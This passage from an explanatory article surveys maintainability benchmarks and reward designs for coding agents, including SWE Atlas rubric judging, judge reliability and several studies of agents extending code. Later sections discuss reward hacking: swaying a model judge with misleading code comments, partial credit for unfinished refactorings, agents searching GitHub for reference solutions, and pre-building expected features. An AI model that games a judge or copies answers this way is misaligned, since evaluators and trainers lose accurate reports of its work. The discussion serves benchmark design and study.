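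In one project, users can already filter records through a pipeline that parses and validates their input. The agent has to add support for filters in a short form, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A maintainable solution converts the short form to the existing representation and passes it to the pipeline, while the tempting shortcut is to write a second parser. The checking program looks for signs of the shortcut, including C++ functions that convert text to numbers and repeated copies of field names and error messages. While building each project, Zhu and colleagues tested the check on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses until it reliably told them apart.

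Twenty-three configurations of models and tools each attempted every project once. The average configuration solved 36.2% of the projects, and the best two, running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 as agents, each solved 57.1%. In 64 of the 483 attempts (13.3%), the code passed every behavioral test and failed only the design check. The success rate was 53.5% on projects that required a single change and 20.6% on projects that required several in sequence, where an early shortcut can make the next change harder.

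These scores may understate what the agents could do in normal use, because the agents could read files but not run commands, and about 9% of all attempts failed to compile.

The design requirements are easier to defend than CodeTaste's reference answers because Zhu and colleagues built each project so that the existing code would suggest the intended solution. They are still one group's opinion. In another project, agents extend a function that adds two integers until it also handles three other number types. Most wrote a separate short function for each type, which failed the check (the text of the paper gives 17 of the 23 configurations, a table in it 13). The check requires a template, a single C++ definition that works for any type:

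```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

The template makes it easier to add a fifth number type. But it also accepts text, because C++ uses the plus sign to join strings as well, so a team that wanted only four number types might prefer the separate functions. As in the discount example, the better design depends on how the code will change later, and here Zhu and colleagues decided that it would need more types.

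No configuration solved the filter project or four others. The agents may all have designed those changes badly, but the checks could also be rejecting acceptable alternatives. Reading the failed submissions would help settle this for each project. Zhu and colleagues inspected the failures, but they report recurring patterns rather than a count of disputed cases. They also published the evaluator, which lets a team change a requirement it disagrees with but could let future models train on the checks.

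## SWE Atlas: refactorings graded against a rubric by a model

Zhu and colleagues had to write a program to check each design requirement, which ruled out requirements that a program can't check. A model judge can grade requirements written in ordinary English. *SWE Atlas*, a set of benchmarks that the data company Scale AI completed in May 2026, uses a model judge to grade refactorings. Experts write a rubric for each task, and the judge checks whether a submission meets each item.

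SWE Atlas has 70 refactoring tasks, from ten open-source projects in six programming languages. In 29, the agent has to break up long functions or separate concerns that the original code mixes together. In another 20, it has to change a public interface and all the code that uses it. In 14, it has to move duplicated code into a shared module, and in the other seven, it has to move code to a more suitable place. The reference solutions change between 35 and 2,073 lines.

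### Tests first, then the rubric

Each task has about 18 tests. A script runs the project's tests on the original code and on the agent's version, along with any hidden tests for a new interface. The submission fails if a relevant test that used to pass now fails, if a hidden test fails, or if the agent edited a test file.

Claude Opus 4.5 then grades the submission against a rubric, which has 17.4 items on average. The items are of four types:

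| Type | What the items cover | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Code maintainability | making the requested structural change and connecting the new code wherever the program needs it | yes |
| Artifact cleanup | removing old definitions, helper functions and unused imports | yes |
| Negative | avoiding specific mistakes, such as deleting a feature instead of moving it | yes |
| Documentation maintainability | updating comments and documentation to match the new structure | no |

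An agent solves a task only if its submission passes the tests and every mandatory item.

Professional software engineers wrote the instructions and rubrics, along with reference solutions that pass the same checks. Each rubric item is supposed to cover one specific point that a grader can judge without outside knowledge. Three other experts independently audited every task, and Scale removed any item that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive.

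At least one published rubric item still looks over-prescriptive. In a task from SimpleLogin, an email service, the agent has to move the code that deletes a customer's domain into "a dedicated utility function". The rubric requires a function called `delete_custom_domain` in the file `app/custom_domain_utils.py`, but the instruction on the *SWE Atlas* leaderboard page includes neither name. The item is fair if the agent also receives an interface specification, as it does in most of the tasks. Without one, an agent that wrote a good function under a different name would fail the whole task.

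### One task from instruction to verdict

k6 is a program that tests how well websites handle heavy traffic. To run its main script, one of its components needed two calls, first to `SetMain` and then to `RunMain`. The instruction asked for a single method, `RunSourceData`, that runs the script directly and returns the stored result if the program calls it again for the same script. It also told the agent to remove `SetMain` and two variables that the program would no longer need.

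Claude Opus 4.7 solved the task. It deleted the old methods, updated the code that called them, and used an existing helper to store results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left all the old code beside it. Its method also reran the script on every call. One hidden test calls the method twice and checks that the second call returns the stored result, so Sonnet failed all three attempts.

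The leftover code is harder to detect with tests, because an unused method doesn't affect what the program does. Sonnet could have fixed the stored result, passed that test and still left two ways to do the same thing, which the rubric is meant to catch.

The full rubric for another k6 task shows how specific the items are. Here the agent moves code that collects and sends data about web requests into a new shared package. The instruction lists eight interfaces, types and functions that the package must contain, with their names and file locations. The task has 14 tests and 18 rubric items, all mandatory:

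- ten check that the new package and its parts exist
- three check that the old package now uses them
- one checks that a connection timeout is now ten seconds
- two check that old definitions are gone
- two check that the agent did not introduce compilation errors or edit existing tests

The requested timeout changes behavior, so this task is not purely a refactoring. The rubric mostly measures whether the agent finished the job, which is worth measuring because an unfinished extraction can leave the code with more duplication than before. None of the 18 items concerns how well the agent wrote the code inside the new package, or whether the package, which the instruction required, was a good idea. The rubric therefore tests much less design judgment than the name "code maintainability" suggests.

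The rubrics let agents pass with code that differs considerably from the reference solution, which is harder under CodeTaste's pattern rules. Scale compared the lines added by successful submissions with those added by the reference solutions, dividing the number of distinct lines they shared by the number of distinct lines in either version. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4.

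### What the tests missed

Scale ran eight models with the same basic tools. Each model passed the tests in 60% to 80% of its attempts. The share of attempts that met all the mandatory rubric items was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, depending on the model.

The best complete result in the paper was 48.57%, by Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With the basic tools, the same model solved 38.60% of the tasks, which is the fairer figure to compare with the test results.

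Most of the failed items concerned maintainability or cleanup. Some agents moved only part of the logic, or created a new module and connected it to only some of the code that needed it. Others merged two implementations and lost a special case that only one of them handled. Agents also often failed at cleanup by copying code into a shared module without deleting the original, or by leaving unused imports behind.

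Agents rarely failed the negative items. When they did, they had usually deleted a feature outright, changed a function's inputs without updating every caller, or made two modules depend on each other. Most models also left outdated comments, but documentation items don't affect the score.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, one unused import fails a task just as a duplicated module does, although a linter can find the import in under a second. Some of the submissions counted as failures in a score of 48.57% may therefore have needed only a trivial correction.

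Success rates also varied with the kind of refactoring. The four best systems in the paper's breakdown solved 57% to 67% of the tasks that involved moving code, which mostly require updating file paths and imports. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 solved about half of the tasks that involved breaking up large pieces of code, while older models solved about a third.

Scores have risen since May. Scale Labs, the company's research division, listed these three systems at the top in October 2026, and the last row gives the leader in May for comparison:

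| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 59.05% ± 6.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 56.67% ± 6.52 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 54.76% ± 6.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 48.57% ± 6.73 |

The order of the top three is uncertain because their margins of error overlap heavily. The true margins are probably wider, because Scale's formula treats each system's 210 attempts, three per task, as independent, although attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If all three attempts at a task always had the same result, the margin would be about 11.5 points.

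The longer trend is much clearer, with Claude Opus models rising from under 20% to about 45% on a subset of 30 tasks in eight months (Siegel, 2026, *SWE Atlas is Complete*). Models were also inconsistent. Siegel reports that across all the *SWE Atlas* benchmarks, they were two to three times as likely to solve a task at least once in three attempts as to solve it every time.

### Scale's validation of the judge

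The judge receives the instruction, one rubric item and the diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed. Its prompt tells it to decide only whether the submission does what the item describes, and not to form its own opinion of the code. This is much easier than rating maintainability from 1 to 10. If the item is "removes the `tracingEnabled` method", the judge can look for that method among the removed lines.

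A diff is less useful for finding what an agent forgot. If one caller still uses the old code, its file may not appear in the diff, and the judge can then notice the omission only if the rubric names the file. Whether an import is unused can also depend on lines the agent didn't change.

To check the judge, Scale had people and three models grade the same 200 rubric items. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders agree on a share pₒ of the cases, and would agree on a share pₑ by chance given how often each says yes,

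κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Opus 4.5 had a kappa of 0.88 with the human graders, GPT-5 had 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.78. In a separate comparison of 1,306 verdicts by newer models, each pair of judges had a kappa between 0.74 and 0.84. Opus 4.5 also graded 510 items five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them.

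These results are strong but not specific to refactoring. The 200 items came from the question-answering and test-writing tasks as well as refactoring, and the repeated grading used only answers to questions. The comparison with people doesn't separate code by Claude models from code by others, so it can't show whether a Claude judge favors Claude's code.

The error rate can also be higher for whole tasks than for single items, even when agreement on single items is high, because one wrong verdict can change a task's result. Suppose a task has 15 mandatory items and the judge wrongly fails 2% of the items that a submission meets. If those errors are independent, a flawless refactoring fails 26% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵). The errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous items, which would make the effect smaller. Measuring agreement on whole-task verdicts would show by how much.

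### A judge that approved almost everything

The results were much worse when a judge gave one verdict on a whole refactoring. In *Refactoring with LLMs*, Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 attempt 61 kinds of refactoring from Martin Fowler's catalog, using up to four prompts for each. Two researchers assessed 229 outputs from each model. Each model then judged the other's outputs, seeing only the name of the refactoring and the code before and after.

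On one set of 229, the judge and the researchers agreed 77.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.047. On the other set they agreed less often, 70.7% of the time, yet kappa was 0.345, which is usually called fair. The paper gives percentages for the first set, and these counts reproduce them:

| | Researchers: success | Researchers: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 174 | 41 | 215 |
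| Judge: failure | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 184 | 45 | 229 |

The two agreed on 174 + 4 = 178 results, or 77.7%. But the judge approved 94% of the results and the researchers approved 80%, so they would often have agreed even if the judge had ignored the code. The expected agreement is

pₑ = 0.939 × 0.803 + 0.061 × 0.197 ≈ 0.766

and therefore

κ = (0.777 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766) ≈ 0.047

A program that approved every refactoring would have agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, more often than this judge did. The judge was nearly useless for catching bad refactorings, because it approved 41 of the 45 that the researchers rejected.

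Some of those 41 may not have been bad code. The paper's text attributes this set to GPT-4o-mini, but the success rates elsewhere in the paper show that it came from DeepSeek, and that 39 of the 45 rejected results came from a prompt that asked for better code without naming a refactoring. The researchers compared results with the catalog's examples, so they could reject a sensible change because it wasn't the expected one. The judge may have accepted some of these changes on their merits, but it was still wrong about whether the named refactoring had succeeded, which was the question in its prompt.

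The researchers agreed with each other more closely, with kappas of 0.774 and 0.864 for the two sets before they discussed their differences. Both models are now old, and a current judge would probably do better. But the experiment shows why a benchmark should report how many bad submissions its judge rejects, as well as overall agreement. A judge used as a gate is meant to reject bad work, and it can have a high agreement rate even if it almost never does so.

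### How a sentence can change the verdict

Judges can also respond to claims about code instead of the code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. The tasks covered writing code, repairing code and writing tests, but not refactoring. A judge chose the better answer in each pair. Zhao and colleagues then added a short note describing the two answers, without changing the answers.

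These are the results for one small judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on pairs of newly written programs:

| Description of the first answer | Judge correct when the first answer is right | Judge correct when the second is right |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Has a confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Is a refined revision of a draft | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Is extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% |

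With the note about tone, the judge chose the first answer about 92% of the time whether or not it was correct, so the code had almost no influence on its decision. Describing an answer as long and detailed made the judge avoid it. This is surprising because model judges often favor longer answers, although the note only described the length.

The notes also affected a stronger GPT judge, though less. To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested this judge only with the correct program first. Its accuracy was 80.0% without a note, 89.2% when the note called that program refined, and 70.0% when the note called it long. The increase could come from better judgment or from a stronger preference for whichever program came first.

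The *SWE Atlas* judge should be harder to influence in this way, because it is a much stronger model than the small Qwen judge and grades one submission at a time against narrow items. But the diff it reads includes the agent's own comments, and one such as "legacy path fully removed" could sway a judge that doesn't check it carefully. Benchmark designers can test for this with little effort by adding false comments to submissions that fail an item and counting how many verdicts change.

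### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

A project's maintainers can reject a change for any reason, including problems that a rubric's writers didn't anticipate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared tests with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from open-source projects, but none of the submissions METR reviewed was ready to merge.

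For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to review agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. SWE-bench doesn't test refactoring, and the agents are no longer current. But the gap between passing the tests and meeting the quality standard is similar to the one in *SWE Atlas*, and here people responsible for the code set that standard.

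The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the same question of whether a maintainer would merge a change. It released version 2.0 in October 2026. In a comparison Anthropic published the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%.

A merge decision reflects what software teams want better than a smell count does, but it combines many considerations. A maintainer may reject a well-structured change because it lacks tests or does more than the project needs. Almukhtar and colleagues found that maintainers also merge code with new linter issues. A merge score is therefore useful for comparing agents on finished work, but it doesn't isolate design quality.

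### From benchmark to training reward

An unreliable judge makes benchmark scores less accurate, and in training the agent also learns from the judge's mistakes. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of bad submission, those submissions earn high rewards and become more common. An error that affects 2% of submissions at the start could affect far more later, so Scale's agreement figures might not hold after training.

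The scoring rule matters too. Since all-or-nothing scoring can stall training on hard tasks, a designer might instead reward the share of items that a submission meets, but this can make unfinished work look good. Here is how the 18 items for the k6 package would score four submissions:

| Submission | Maintainability items met | Cleanup items met | Mistakes avoided | Share of items | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
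| Unchanged | 0 of 14 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 11% | fail |
| New package added, but nothing uses it | 10 of 14 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 67% | fail |
| New package in use, old definitions left behind | 14 of 14 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 89% | fail |
| Complete | 14 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% | pass |

The second submission leaves the project with two copies of the same code, which is worse than making no change, but it earns six times the reward. If no attempt in a group earns a higher reward, group relative policy optimization would teach the agent to make this kind of change. A designer could avoid this by giving no credit for the new package until the program uses it and the old code is gone.

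All-or-nothing scoring would encourage an agent to remove old definitions and update every caller. Both changes would help on most tasks, and both improve real code. Each task has its own rubric, so the agent couldn't succeed everywhere by memorizing one list of items. But two complete submissions get the same score even if one is much better organized, so the agent would learn how to finish refactorings but not how to choose between designs.

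The number of judge calls is another obstacle. The judge grades one item at a time, so a group of eight attempts at one task would need about 140 calls. A program could check many of the items instead, as in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, leaving the judge only those that require interpretation. Searching for a method that should have been removed is faster than asking a model, and a misleading comment wouldn't affect the result.

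A cheaper option is a reward model, which is trained to score outputs directly. Themis, a family of reward models for code, scores several criteria instead of correctness alone. This lets the designer reward maintainability separately, but the designer still has to decide how much each criterion counts.

Most of the ways to exploit a rubric judge are still predictions. The *SWE Atlas* paper warns that future models may overfit to its rubrics' vocabulary or its set of projects, but doesn't report a model doing so. It asks developers not to train on the benchmark. The partial-credit problem follows from the rubric's arithmetic, and the risk from misleading comments is an inference from Zhao and colleagues' experiment. They measured how easily a note can sway a judge, but no agent learned to write such notes to earn a reward.

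Scale checked its own runs for one kind of cheating, looking up the solution online. This was possible because the agents had internet access and the reference solutions came from public projects. In four of 210 attempts, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.3 Codex searched a GitHub site that hosts the source files of public projects. All four attempts failed, so the searches didn't raise any scores. Scale recommends turning off internet access in future versions. A training run would need the same precaution, because a copied solution would pass the tests and the rubric.

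Kadam could use a model judge to check the analyzer loop because the loop wasn't optimizing for the judge's score. If the judge supplies the reward, someone has to check its verdicts against a measure that the agent isn't trained on, such as regular blind reviews by maintainers.

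## Later changes as a test of maintainability

A metric or a model judge can only predict how easy code will be to change. Requesting the next change and seeing how the work goes is a more direct measure than a count of code smells or a rubric-based judgment, because the ISO standard defines maintainability in terms of such work. The result also depends on how hard the change is and who makes it, so a useful test has to separate those influences from that of the code itself.

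### Giving later rounds more weight

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows projects over many rounds of work. Each of its 100 tasks uses two versions of a real Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents develop the older version until it passes the newer version's tests or they reach the limit of 20 rounds. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements in plain language, and a second agent implements them.

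Let n₀ be the number of these tests that the older version passes, n* the number that the newer version passes, and nᵢ the number that pass after round i. The progress after round i is

aᵢ = (nᵢ − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if nᵢ ≥ n₀, otherwise aᵢ = (nᵢ − n₀) / n₀

A value of 1 means that the agents have closed the whole gap, and −1 means that they have broken every test that passed at the start. EvoScore is a weighted average over N rounds:

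EvoScore = (γ·a₁ + γ²·a₂ + … + γᴺ·a_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

With γ = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and a larger γ gives later rounds more weight. With γ = 2 and three rounds, the weights are 2, 4 and 8:

| Pattern of work | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start, then decline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Steady improvement | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
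| Refactoring first | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The first two agents have the same mean, but the one that does better in later rounds has the higher EvoScore. The third agent spends its first round refactoring, which passes no new tests. It has the lowest mean and the highest EvoScore, so the choice of γ determines whether early refactoring is rewarded. A no-op submission scores zero in every round.

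However, a rising score need not come from good structure, because a strong agent may keep making progress even in muddled code. As γ grows, EvoScore depends more on how much the agent finished by the last round. The instructions also limit the implementing agent to changes that the requirements need, which discourages the early refactoring that the weights should reward.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, most of which broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. On the tasks that the models solved, 15 of the 20 wrote code with a better Pylint score than the developers' code, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index. Most of these models would therefore have scored higher than the developers under a reward based on a linter such as Pylint.

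The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' extra lines went into improving the code's structure. The lower index is consistent with that, since it falls when an agent adds branches to an existing function instead of writing a new one. But the developers' version contains everything they did over dozens of commits, including work that no test required, so some of the extra lines may be extra features.

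### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts agents from an empty folder, so they make every design decision themselves. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and its earlier code, but no memory of writing it. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent can't see the tests. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages, so an agent that built Python into every part of the program has a lot to rewrite.

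Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decline. One is structural erosion, which also rose in the web applications that Librarian refactored. Each function f has a mass that combines its cyclomatic complexity v with its length:

mass(f) = v(f) · √(lines in f)

erosion = total mass of functions with v above 10 / total mass of all functions

The other, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

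The discount function from the first section has a complexity of 13, so if it were alone in its file, erosion would be 100%. Splitting it into three helpers would lower erosion to zero, and so would using the single shared rule. Only the verbosity measure could separate the two versions, by flagging the near-identical helpers. Erosion also has a sharp cutoff, since it counts a function of complexity 11 in full but ignores one of complexity 10.

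Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never wrote a helper for them. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects:

| | Verbosity | Erosion | Histories in which erosion rose |
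|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' code | 0.44 | 0.68 | 77% |
| Open-source projects | 0.19 | 0.34 | 53% |

The paper also reports that agents' code eroded about five times as fast as human code, but that ratio is hard to interpret. Each agent checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while the human figure comes from sampled commits, many of them in large projects that a single commit barely changes.

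Orlanski and colleagues then gave three models a prompt that listed wasteful and over-engineered patterns to avoid. In this table, an agent passes a checkpoint only if its code passes every test so far, including those from earlier checkpoints:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
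| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The agents wrote cleaner code from the start, but in most cases it still got worse with each checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4's code improved. A second prompt, which told the agent to write a plan first, had smaller effects on both measures and also lowered the share of checkpoints passed.

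Halving the erosion didn't help these agents at later checkpoints, as it should have if eroded code was holding them back. The prompt may have hidden the benefit by making the agents perform worse in other ways, for example by drawing their attention away from edge cases. GPT-5.5's drop was also only 11 of 196 checkpoints, so part of it may be chance. Still, the result does not support the idea that a lower erosion score makes an agent's next task easier.

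### The same task from two starting points

Agents without the prompt also did worse as the problems went on. They passed the tests of the main new features at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start and 35.5% at the end. Their own bad code could have caused the drop, or the later features could have been harder.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations by giving an agent each later task twice, once starting from the code as the project's developers left it and once from the code as the same agent left it. The task and hidden tests are the same both times. The benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each running on two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at the second and third tasks.

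The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is a poor explanation for the later deficit. Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's own code passed the tests for all the earlier tasks:

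| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

Neither difference in the last row is statistically significant. The deficit came from code that was already failing. Agents got every test to pass in only 1.9% of the attempts that started from such code.

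One project, a library for reading patches, shows how a fault can spread. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek's model, had to add a way to load a patch from a string. Its version split the string into lines and dropped the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. For the next task, the agent found its own splitting code, reused it in another function and failed again. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

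Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mostly failing tests rather than code that is hard to work with. For their setting this is convincing, and it agrees with the prompt experiment in SlopCodeBench. It is weak evidence against the broader claim that poor structure slows later agents, for several reasons:

- The median project has only 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' median change was 17 lines in one file. An agent can read most of such a project before editing it, however badly organized it is.
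- A sequence has three tasks, which gives bad structure little time to accumulate.
- The researchers left pure refactorings out of the sequences, so they never tested whether a refactoring helps the next task.
- The comparison is between authors. Agent-written code that passes its tests may be well structured, and the experiment doesn't compare well-structured code with badly structured code.

In one case from the paper, structure did matter. An agent had to make old Python 2 code in a job-scheduling library run under Python 3. The developers defined replacements for two outdated names once, for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, other parts of the file relied on the shared definitions, and the agent's version failed eight of ten tests because the names didn't exist.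 This was partly bad luck, since the people who wrote the later code worked from the developers' version. But one shared definition is also more maintainable, and no test could have detected the difference when the agent made its choice.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agents' code was less maintainable than developers' code even when it passed the existing tests. They emptied selected functions in projects from four coding benchmarks and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed every existing test without solving the benchmark's task. An agent then attempted that task on both the developers' version and the rewritten one. The success rate was lower on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and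 in 64.3% of those it was the attempt on the developers' code.

Differences in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume or length between the two starting versions did not predict which attempt would succeed. The best predictor in the starting code was whether the agent had changed how it checks inputs or handles errors, for instance by returning an empty value where the developers' version raised an error. With such a change, the odds that only the attempt on the developers' code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. However, a model judge could link only about a fifth of the failures to such a change.

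The two experiments therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. In both, the identifiable damage came from behavior that earlier work had got wrong, and Patel and colleagues add that ordinary tests can miss such errors. The larger deficit in Patel and colleagues' experiment may also be due to older models and larger projects. Models may also have seen the developers' versions during training, which would make those versions easier to work with. Pan and colleagues raise the same concern about their own benchmark.

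Training therefore needs a sound behavior check first. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used a strict one to train the model Kimi K2.7 Code. The reward was the share of a task's target checks that passed, and it dropped to zero if any test of existing behavior failed. The trained model improved on benchmarks outside its training data, and on tasks it newly solved, it avoided breaking behavior that was supposed to stay the same.

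### Cleaning up the code first

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) come closest to testing whether a refactoring helps. They built six pairs of repositories. In each pair, the repositories behaved the same, but SonarQube reported fewer violations in the "cleaner" one. Agents made three of the pairs by cleaning up a messy project, and the other three by merging functions, copying logic and adding dead code in a clean one. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube.

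Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs. The task descriptions named no files or functions, and the hidden tests used only the program's public interface, so they worked equally well on both versions.

Cleaner code did not raise the agent's success rate. Its solutions passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones, though rates this high left little room for an improvement to show. On the cleaner versions, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. But the difference in tokens was not consistent across tasks. Excluding six control tasks, the agent used fewer tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11.

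Two tasks suggest that a clean-up reduced token use when it made the relevant code easier to find. In BCEL, a library for analyzing compiled Java programs, the clean-up replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call about ten named helpers each. The agent could then search for the helper it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In Genie, a system for launching computing jobs, the clean-up extracted helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged. The agent had more places to read and no easier way to find the right one, and it used 8% more tokens. Both clean-ups would have earned a reward for extracting methods.

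The same contrast appeared across the benchmark. Tasks that crossed several modules used 10.7% fewer input tokens on the cleaner versions, while tasks in a single complex region used 1.8% more. But across ten runs of the same task on the same version, the highest input token count was typically two and a half times the lowest, so the results for single tasks are only suggestive.

### Code that is easy for agents and code that is easy for people

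Agents did all of these later tasks. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 151 human participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended one of the resulting programs, assigned at random, without AI.

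The researchers found no significant difference in how long the second group took or in the CodeHealth of what they wrote. They could have missed a small effect, so the two kinds of code may still differ in maintainability. The experiment also dates from late 2024, before coding agents were common, so people had supervised the AI-assisted code closely as they wrote it.

Its design is the most useful part here. Randomly giving half the developers a refactored program and half the original would answer the question that Meta's before-and-after comparison left open. Such an experiment would be expensive, however, because every data point takes a professional's working time.

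*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether agents could stand in for those developers. It tests whether a score that predicts human effort also predicts an agent's. Four agents reviewed each of 465 pull requests, and a fifth fixed the problems they reported. The researchers repeated the process with three models.

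Each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model, after adjustment for the size of the change. The agents used 22% to 35% fewer tokens on a typical healthy pull request, with a score of 9.7, than on a typical unhealthy one, with a score of 2.8. They wrote about as many comments on healthy code as on unhealthy code, but read more when the code was unhealthy.

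The association disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for file length. The median length was 2,146 lines for unhealthy code and 128 for healthy code. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues interpret file length as the way poor health raises the cost. The data fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that long files cost more to read and the rest of the score adds nothing. The difference matters for a reward because an agent can shorten files by splitting them at arbitrary points. Borg, of CodeScene, worked on both studies, but the token study's main analysis was registered in advance.

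Agents and people probably share some needs when reading code. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an experiment in which replacing meaningful names with uninformative ones cut GPT-4o's accuracy at summarizing code from 87.3% to 58.7%. Good names evidently help models much as they help people, even though renaming is only a cosmetic edit.

Other needs may differ between people and agents. Duplication may cause more trouble for people, because an agent can update six copies of a calculation in seconds, while a person may miss one. Long files may cause more trouble for agents, because an agent usually starts each session with no memory of the project and has to read them again, while a person who has worked on the code for years knows where to look. These are guesses, since none of these experiments gave people and agents the same tasks on the same two versions of a program. The ISO definition refers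 to the "intended maintainers", and a team that rewards refactorings for helping later agents has in effect decided that its maintainers will be agents.

### A reward from held-out tasks

A training process could still use later tasks as the reward. It would work like this:

1. Take a project at some point in its history and choose several later changes as test tasks. Hide them from the agent that does the refactoring.
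2. Let the agent refactor the code, and give it zero if the result fails the behavior check.
3. Run the tests for the later tasks on the refactored code, and drop any task that already passes.
4. Have a separate agent, which never changes during training, attempt the remaining tasks many times on both the original and the refactored code.

If the separate agent succeeds on a share p₀ of its attempts on the original and p₁ on the refactored version, the reward is

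R = p₁ − p₀

A no-op submission earns zero on average, and a cosmetic edit earns something only if it helps with later changes. Nobody has to specify the right design in advance. In the discount example, with tasks from the project's real history, the choice between the shared rule and the separate helpers would depend on what the shop later needed. These tasks may still slightly favor the original design, because the developers planned their later changes around the code they had.

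An agent could still exploit this reward, though less easily than a metric. It could guess which features are coming and build them early. Step 3 catches this only if the feature is complete. In SWE-Maintain, 647 later tasks started from code that passed all earlier tests, and ten of them were already solved, even though agents had no reason to build features early. An agent could also fill the code with comments addressed to the next agent. Some of these would be good documentation, but others would help only with the test.

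The larger problem is noise. With n independent runs on each version and a success rate near p, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

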